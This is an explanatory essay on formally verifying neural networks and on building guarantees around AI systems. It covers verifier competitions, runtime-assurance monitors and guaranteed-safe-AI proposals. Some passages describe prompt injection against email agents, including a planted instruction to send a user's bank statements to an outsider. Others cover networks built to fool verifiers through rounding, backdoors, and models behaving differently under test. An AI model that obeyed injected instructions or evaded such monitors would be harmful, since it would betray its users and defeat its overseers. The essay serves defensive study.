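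In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that answering such questions about ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every SAT problem, so there is probably no such method. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For the condition "p or q or r", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The inputs could also be fractions, so for each input the network computes ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes every condition 1 and every check on the inputs 0.

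The result applies to the worst case, and small networks of this kind can still be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas whose answers the designer knew in advance. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly.

### ACAS Xu

The first standard test for neural network verifiers came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for four different turns and for not turning. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

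Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit. This property is stronger than local robustness because it covers a whole class of situations that people can describe. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 combinations of property and network.

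Verifying them originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three verifiers solved all 186. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds, excluding startup time. The properties were true in 139 cases and false in 47.

### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 tasks solved, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437.

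The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in its 24 main benchmarks. These are the results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Tasks solved | Share | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

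SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never splits into cases. Its result suggests that almost half of the tasks need no branch-and-bound. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came within two percentage points of a tool that several research groups have developed over years.

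The winner's 94% is partly due to easy tasks. Almost a third of the tasks involve two tiny networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without them, its share falls to 91%. The results vary a lot between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters (weights) in each | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
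| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 tasks. Some of those tasks change only a single pixel, which leaves few units with an uncertain sign.

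Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it to have tight bounds, but this makes it less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained this way. Two of them are built to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel. The more accurate of these labels 57.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly on this dataset, which has only ten types of object. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network is both correct and robust on 34.6% of the test images. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the benchmark's 60,000 tasks, and on 14% of those for the hardest network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

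### When verifiers are wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a verifier reports that a property holds, there is usually nothing to check, so competition organisers accept the answer unless another tool finds a counterexample. An incorrect answer therefore earns full points if no tool contradicts it.

In 2025 the competition's organisers scored the results under two rules, counting 437 incorrect answers from the tool SobolBox under one and 55 under the other. One of the rules accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it again, while the other allowed a discrepancy of one in a million. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound, which means they are not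 proofs.

The higher count is probably more accurate. On the 1,080 sentence tasks, α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples and proved the other 433 properties. Under the stricter rule, SobolBox received credit for proving 795. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 362 of those answers were wrong, but the rule penalised only 21. On 200 tasks with CIFAR-100 images, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples and another tool, NNV, with 190 proofs, so at least 19 tasks had two contradictory answers that both earned points. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

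In 2026 a tool called Agate gave 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, including eight on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. Researchers created the benchmark's networks to have counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer was also on this benchmark.

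The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small separate program could then check the proof, as Lean's kernel does. Several research groups have published ways to do this, but the competition doesn't require proofs yet.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

A proof can be correct about the network's mathematics and still be wrong about the network that people run. Most proofs treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. The order of operations then matters. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. As a result,

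(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

An attacker can put this calculation inside a network and multiply the result by a large weight, so that the network works normally if the result is 1 and misclassifies images if it is 0. A verifier that adds the numbers in the second order gets the exact answer, 1, and may prove the network safe. But a graphics processor that adds them in the first order gets 0, so the network misclassifies images when it runs there.

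Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means that the verifier's limits on a network's output hold for the exact output, from practical soundness, which means that the limits hold for the output the deployed computer produces. Rounding the limits outward, a standard precaution, gives only theoretical soundness. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

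These networks were designed to fool a verifier. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the differences between scores, so a proof that leaves some margin will probably still hold. The attack matters most when someone gets a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe.

Rounding also affects ordinary networks when the output is very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and required each input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against other tools.

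### Randomized smoothing

Branch-and-bound has to analyse individual units, which limits the size of network it can handle. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works on a network of any size that people can afford to run many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known version in 2019. It builds a new classifier around the network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
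2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label. If p is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can change the new classifier's answer:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

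The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The top label's probability falls most if that label covers everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below t. This is more than one half as long as r is less than R.

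Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate a lower limit from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Although the theorem itself is certain, p is an estimate, so the stated radius for each image has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being too large. Unlike the earlier limit on a program's failure rate, this bound holds against an attacker, because the tester controls the noise and the theorem covers every change within the radius.

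Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, with a network far too large for exact verifiers at the time. For 49% of the test images, the new classifier was correct and had a radius of at least 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of 0.5 evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values could alter each by only 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, but could alter a single pixel much more by concentrating the change there.

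The guarantee applies to the new classifier, not the original network, so anyone deploying the classifier has to run the network many times for each answer. Rounding can undermine this guarantee too. In 2023, Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein showed that when the method uses floating-point noise, it can certify changes as safe that alter the classifier's answer, and they proposed a fix.

### Transformers

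Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks. In a transformer, attention lets each part of the input draw information from the others. To calculate how much, it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If both numbers equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow for −1. The transformer then applies softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known, so a verifier can then represent it exactly, but softmax is curved whatever the signs of its inputs.

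The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one because transformers are so hard to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each task allows changes of 1/255 per pixel. The designers left out images for which a search found a counterexample or a basic method found a proof, so α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the remaining, harder cases.

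A tool called ACT reported all 200 of these properties as proved. The organisers accepted this result because no other tool found a counterexample. That is weak evidence, because the designers had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

For models that process text, researchers want to prove that an attacker can't change the answer by replacing words. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues certified small transformers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and some of the proofs covered replacing words with synonyms. In *ZonoGPT* (September 2026), the developers of NeuralSAT have begun work on GPT models, which generate text.

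The competition's sentence tasks don't require verifying a transformer. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated different wordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. The verifier has to show that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. In 2026, the network's answer changed within 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

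Neither a proof nor a counterexample establishes how the network handles real sentences. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no sentence produces. A proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A prover could do better with information about how a network works. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. In the main experiment, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63. This task has a complete specification, and there are only 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

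The researchers wanted a shorter proof. They first examined the weights and worked out the method that the networks had learned. Attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can follow the same steps:

1. Compare how much attention the largest number receives with how much smaller ones receive.
2. Calculate how strongly each number, once copied, favours the correct answer over each wrong one.
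3. Add up the greatest possible effect of everything else in the network.
4. Count the lists for which the correct answer must still win.

The result is a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy over all the lists. Such a proof is compact because it handles many lists at once. Gross and colleagues tried more than 100 variants and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, and that a more faithful explanation of the network gave tighter ones.

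The main obstacle was the third step. Trained weights contain small irregularities that look like noise and have no simple description. Suppose 100 of them can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a shift of 1. The problem is worse in larger networks, where errors also pass from one layer to the next.

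A follow-up by Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 pairs to combine. The proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and for 45% of the networks they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The researchers couldn't get useful guarantees from earlier explanations of the same kind of network. This is good evidence that a proof can test whether an explanation is complete, but the time saved was small, and both projects needed people to figure out how the network worked.

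### What stands in the way for large language models

The largest language models are far bigger than any network in these experiments. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition and 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2 also has many more layers, and limits tend to get looser with each layer. In the small network above, ranges gave a limit twice as large as the true maximum after one layer of ReLU units. If each of 100 layers loosened the limit by the same factor, the final limit would be about 10^30 times too large.

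For some properties, the only obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation. Suppose we want a model to give the same yes-or-no answer when someone replaces words in a 20-word question with synonyms. If each word has five listed synonyms, there are 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions of the question. The specification is precise, and better bounds or faster computers could make a proof possible. Randomized smoothing and similar methods can give statistical guarantees for such properties, but each answer then requires many runs of the model.

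Nobody knows how to state some other properties precisely enough to prove them. People may want a model never to help anyone build a weapon, but whether a paragraph about chemistry helps depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do. No one has expressed this requirement as a condition on the model's output, which a verifier would need no matter how fast it was.

Researchers could train a second network to label answers as harmful and prove that the model never produces an answer with that label. The proof would rule out harmful answers only if the second network labeled them correctly. One of the competition's benchmarks already has this limitation. It uses a trained network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and a proof covers only the versions that this network can generate.

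Some requirements, such as never revealing a particular password in plain text, are easy to write down but hard to prove about a network. In these cases, checking the network's output is easier than verifying the network itself. A few lines of ordinary code can block any answer that contains the password, and engineers can prove that code correct with the methods they use for other software.

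## Guarantees for systems that contain learned components

An unsafe command to a machine is harder to recognise than a forbidden password in a model's answer, because the command may look harmless and cause a crash a few seconds later. Engineers therefore use runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked mechanism monitors an unverified component and overrides it when it nears an unsafe state. The learned component, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, can remain hard to understand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that its aim is to limit the authority of a learned controller, not to verify the controller itself.

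### Keeping a safe state within reach

Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, the design combines an unverified controller, a verified monitor and switch, and a backup controller. They repeat these steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the command would lead and tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
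3. If it could, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose a neural network controls a car's speed, a fixed obstacle lies ahead, and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of v m/s, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. Every half second, the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Distance needed if the monitor accepts | Decision |
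|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 60 m | 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m | accept |
| 0.5 s | 21 m/s | 49.75 m | 10.75 + 48.4 = 59.15 m | reject and brake |

The fourth column is the sum of the distance the car covers while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. After the monitor rejects the second command, the car brakes from 21 m/s and stops 5.65 m short of the obstacle.

The monitor has to check whether the car could still stop after carrying out the proposed command. If it checked only whether the car could stop now, it would accept the second command too, because the car needs 44.1 m to stop and has 49.75 m. Half a second later the car would need 48.4 m and have only 39 m, so it would hit the obstacle at about 9.7 m/s.

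The safety proof's only invariant is that the car's distance to the obstacle is at least its braking distance. The monitor accepts only commands that preserve this invariant. Braking also preserves it, because each metre the car travels while braking shortens both distances by a metre. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

The guarantee assumes that the brakes work as expected. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car at 21 m/s needs 73.5 m to stop, so the car in the example would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. Designers could assume that every road is wet, but the braking distance from 20 m/s would then rise from 40 m to about 67 m, and the backup would take over far more often than necessary.

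The proof also assumes that the monitor is given the obstacle's correct position. If the position comes from a network that analyses camera images, and the network misses the obstacle, the monitor will approve everything. A second copy of the network would probably miss it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is part of a line of research that applies the Simplex idea to perception by combining a learned detector with a simpler safety component that has different weaknesses.

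Some good backup controllers are hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check the backup's plans while the system runs. Before accepting a new command, the system needs a plan from the backup for staying safe afterwards. If the plan passes the check, the system accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands.

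### Runtime assurance in flight

In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a well-known safeguard against pilots' mistakes. Here the pilot is the unverified controller. The system compares a map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and takes over only when that escape is about to become impossible. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

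Learned controllers have flown with similar protection. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16, including practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft can return control to its ordinary flight software when it exceeds set limits, and the safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. According to DARPA, they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the AI. Even 21 flights without an intervention would show, with 95% confidence, only that the AI needs one on at most about 13% of such flights.

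### Shielding

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a system may have to crash a machine before it learns to avoid crashing. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield, a program that blocks the learner's unsafe actions both during and after training. A shield can let the learner choose among the safe actions, whereas a Simplex monitor hands control to a backup.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step, even when it stands still, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. We can find the safe actions by working backwards from failure. A robot with no charge that is one step from the charger has failed. A robot with one unit that is two steps away will fail, because whatever it does next, it will have no charge and still be at least one step away. Repeating this argument rules out every state in which the charge is less than the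 distance to the charger.

The shield therefore allows an action only if the remaining charge will be at least the distance to the charger. With five units at distance 3, the robot may move one step further away, leaving it with four units at distance 4. The shield then allows only a step towards the charger.

For a model with a finite number of states, a computer can work out these rules. But the guarantee applies only to the model. If an old battery sometimes loses two units in a step, the robot can run out of charge even while obeying the shield.

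In an unpredictable environment, every action may carry some risk. Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) therefore designed shields that use a model checker to calculate the probability that each action leads to failure, and block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This always leaves the learner at least one action to take, and it reduces the risk of failure but does not eliminate it.

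### How aviation regulators treat learned components

Aviation rules for ordinary software call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative, called learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, measure how well the model handles new data, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

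The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and only models that stop learning before approval. It leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, also describes a development process for models that developers train in advance.

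None of this proves that the model is correct. If too much uncertainty about the model remains, developers can limit what it controls or add a monitor. ASTM International, another standards body, has published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. Runtime assurance appeals to some engineers mainly because they can put most of the verification work into the monitor and backup, and so certify a controller that could never meet current standards by itself.

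### Checks around language-model agents

An agent that reads email and uses tools is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same form, so it can't reliably distinguish the two. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which relied on training, prompting or filtering. Their attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

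In a safer design, as with the car's neural network, the model proposes an action and ordinary code determines whether to carry it out. The simplest version is a permission check on every tool call. In December 2025 Amazon announced such checks for agents on its cloud, using rules written in its policy language, Cedar. The check runs outside the model, so text that manipulates the model's output can't change the rules.

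Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, restricts the tools that an agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them. It reduced attackers' success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, bank payments and similar tasks while attackers try to divert them.

Permission checks work less well when an action is right in one context and wrong in another, such as sending a file. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also tracks where information comes from:

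1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It returns values of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to see it. A value calculated from others inherits all their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

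Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a message from the landlord and send the summary to a flatmate. The message contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. The second model may try to follow that instruction, but it cannot send anything, and the program contains no step that opens a bank statement.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. It also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the undefended agent. The design is particularly awkward for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model writes the program before the second one reads the email.

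Fixed types limit how much an attacker can pass through the second model. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a date within a given year carries fewer than nine. A summary has no such limit, so the landlord's message could put a false statement in it that the rent has doubled, and the agent would send that to the flatmate without breaking any rule.

These checks determine which actions are possible, but they don't establish whether a permitted action is wise or honest. A customer-service agent allowed to give refunds of up to $200 each could follow that rule and still cost the company $100,000 by giving 500 of them. Engineers can add a daily limit of $2,000 and prove that the code enforces it whatever the model does, but they can't prove that the refunds go to the customers who deserve them.

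The guarantee also depends on the code that enforces the rules. CaMeL's designers argued for its security from the design but didn't machine-check the interpreter. The verified software covered earlier could provide a firmer base. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which a helicopter and other systems with verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, held up against sustained attacks by a red team. Even if an agent in an isolated seL4 component were wrong about everything, it could reach the rest of the machine only through channels that the designers provided or that the proof doesn't cover.

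### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees to cover how a system's actions affect the world, as well as which actions it is permitted to take. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a three-part framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The last column of this table is based on their example of a self-driving car.

| Part | Purpose | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
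| World model | Predicts how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain | The car, other road users, the road and the weather |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | Driving rules in order of priority, with a smaller set for unfamiliar conditions |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking a rule |

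A world model is necessary to link the AI's output to injuries, because without that link a condition on the output can't express "no one gets hurt". The simple formula for braking distance was such a model. The verifier can check each output separately, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by the safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests through fuzzing to proofs that people can read. Only the top three of the 11 verifier levels give strong guarantees, and the lowest of those three relies on a finite search that leaves a known amount of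 the system's behaviour unchecked.

The framework allows for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI meets its specification for n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε, the upper bound on the chance of failure at each step, is one in a million and the AI takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability of no failure is about 92% over a day but practically zero over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

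### The case for guarantees

The argument begins with the fact that months of testing can miss a dangerous behaviour in a model. Someone who plants a backdoor can also make it practically impossible to detect without the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in use. Bridge engineers faced a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

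Guarantees could also help people who don't trust one another. A regulator or a rival country could examine the specification and check the proof without relying on the developer's word. Once the specifications and tools exist, verifying another AI system might take little effort, which would give companies less reason to skip safety work.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

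They also propose describing a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. A guarantee based on such a range can be sound, but the system may be too cautious to be useful. A pedestrian who stands 3 m from the road and can run at 3 m/s could be in a car's path after one second. If the car must be able to stop within that second and brakes at 5 m/s², it can't pass such a pedestrian at more than 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

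Another proposal, from the talk *Provably Safe AI* published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is to replace the network with ordinary code. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn the method it had learned into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The talk calls this a toy example, but uses it to support a law against any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that lacks quantitative safety limits. Doing the same for AGI would be far harder than for addition, because nobody has a precise specification for most of what a general system does.

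### Objections from Andrew Dickson

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees of this kind won't arrive soon enough to protect people from the most serious AI threats. He criticizes both the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

Dickson's first objection is that people can prove theorems about symbols, but not about physical objects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

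Biology is much harder to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson says that to predict how a new virus will affect people, we would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

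*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, makes the same point about biology. The speaker supports verified software but says it can't replace other work on AI safety.

Defining harm is a separate problem. A genuine photo can mislead people when presented out of context, so proving that a chatbot "never misinforms" would require a definition of misinformation that accounts for how people use its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and warn that an AI may exploit any gap between a measurable substitute and what people care about.

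A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson argues against a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Besides their more ambitious examples, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A program can compare a DNA sequence with a list without simulating a human body. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones, including those that a powerful AI might design, which worry Dickson most.

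Proponents also say that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. That has worked for software such as seL4. Nobody can redesign human bodies or societies this way, so this reply is most convincing for machines and infrastructure.

Dickson's last objection is that even a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular device matches the one in the proof. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would still have to know that it matches and has no hidden circuits like the hardware trojans described earlier. People who use a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Dickson concludes that the proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

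Proponents suggest building hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys when opened. A device could then use a key to prove its identity remotely. This would reduce inspections, but people would still have to trust the factory that made the device. Ammann, who runs a British research programme based on these ideas, lists the same problem among the programme's open challenges: people need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are using.

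### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme and has committed £59 million to it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to build tools for modelling and proof, develop AI that could use them, and apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to use gatekeepers for powerful AI everywhere.

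Much of that plan has changed. An archived call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* shows that the agency had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the AI work and had funded up to five teams to prepare proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the agency cancelled the award because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

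Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. In 2026 it invited teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical software and hardware they could, and invited other teams to attack the results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

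The results ARIA has described so far are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA hasn't reported a deployed system with the kind of guarantee it originally wanted, but the programme runs until the end of 2027.

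ARIA attributes the change mainly to the pace of AI, so the change doesn't show that the mathematics failed. In practice, however, the programme has moved towards the uses that Dickson considers realistic. ARIA still hopes to certify physical systems later, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

In July 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It states that current techniques for formal verification and other quantitative guarantees can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so this assessment doesn't come only from sceptics of such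 guarantees.

The consensus still recommends research on such guarantees, including proofs about AI-written code, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the measures that contain the model. Each has a more precise specification than the model's behaviour does. Other directions include building systems from smaller verified components and having an AI that takes no actions itself estimate whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous. That estimate would also come from a learned component, so its error limits would need their own justification.

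A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including runtime assurance and least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs). Casper and Mindermann say that the evidence for the principles varies considerably, and that practices for systems of many interacting agents are still under research.
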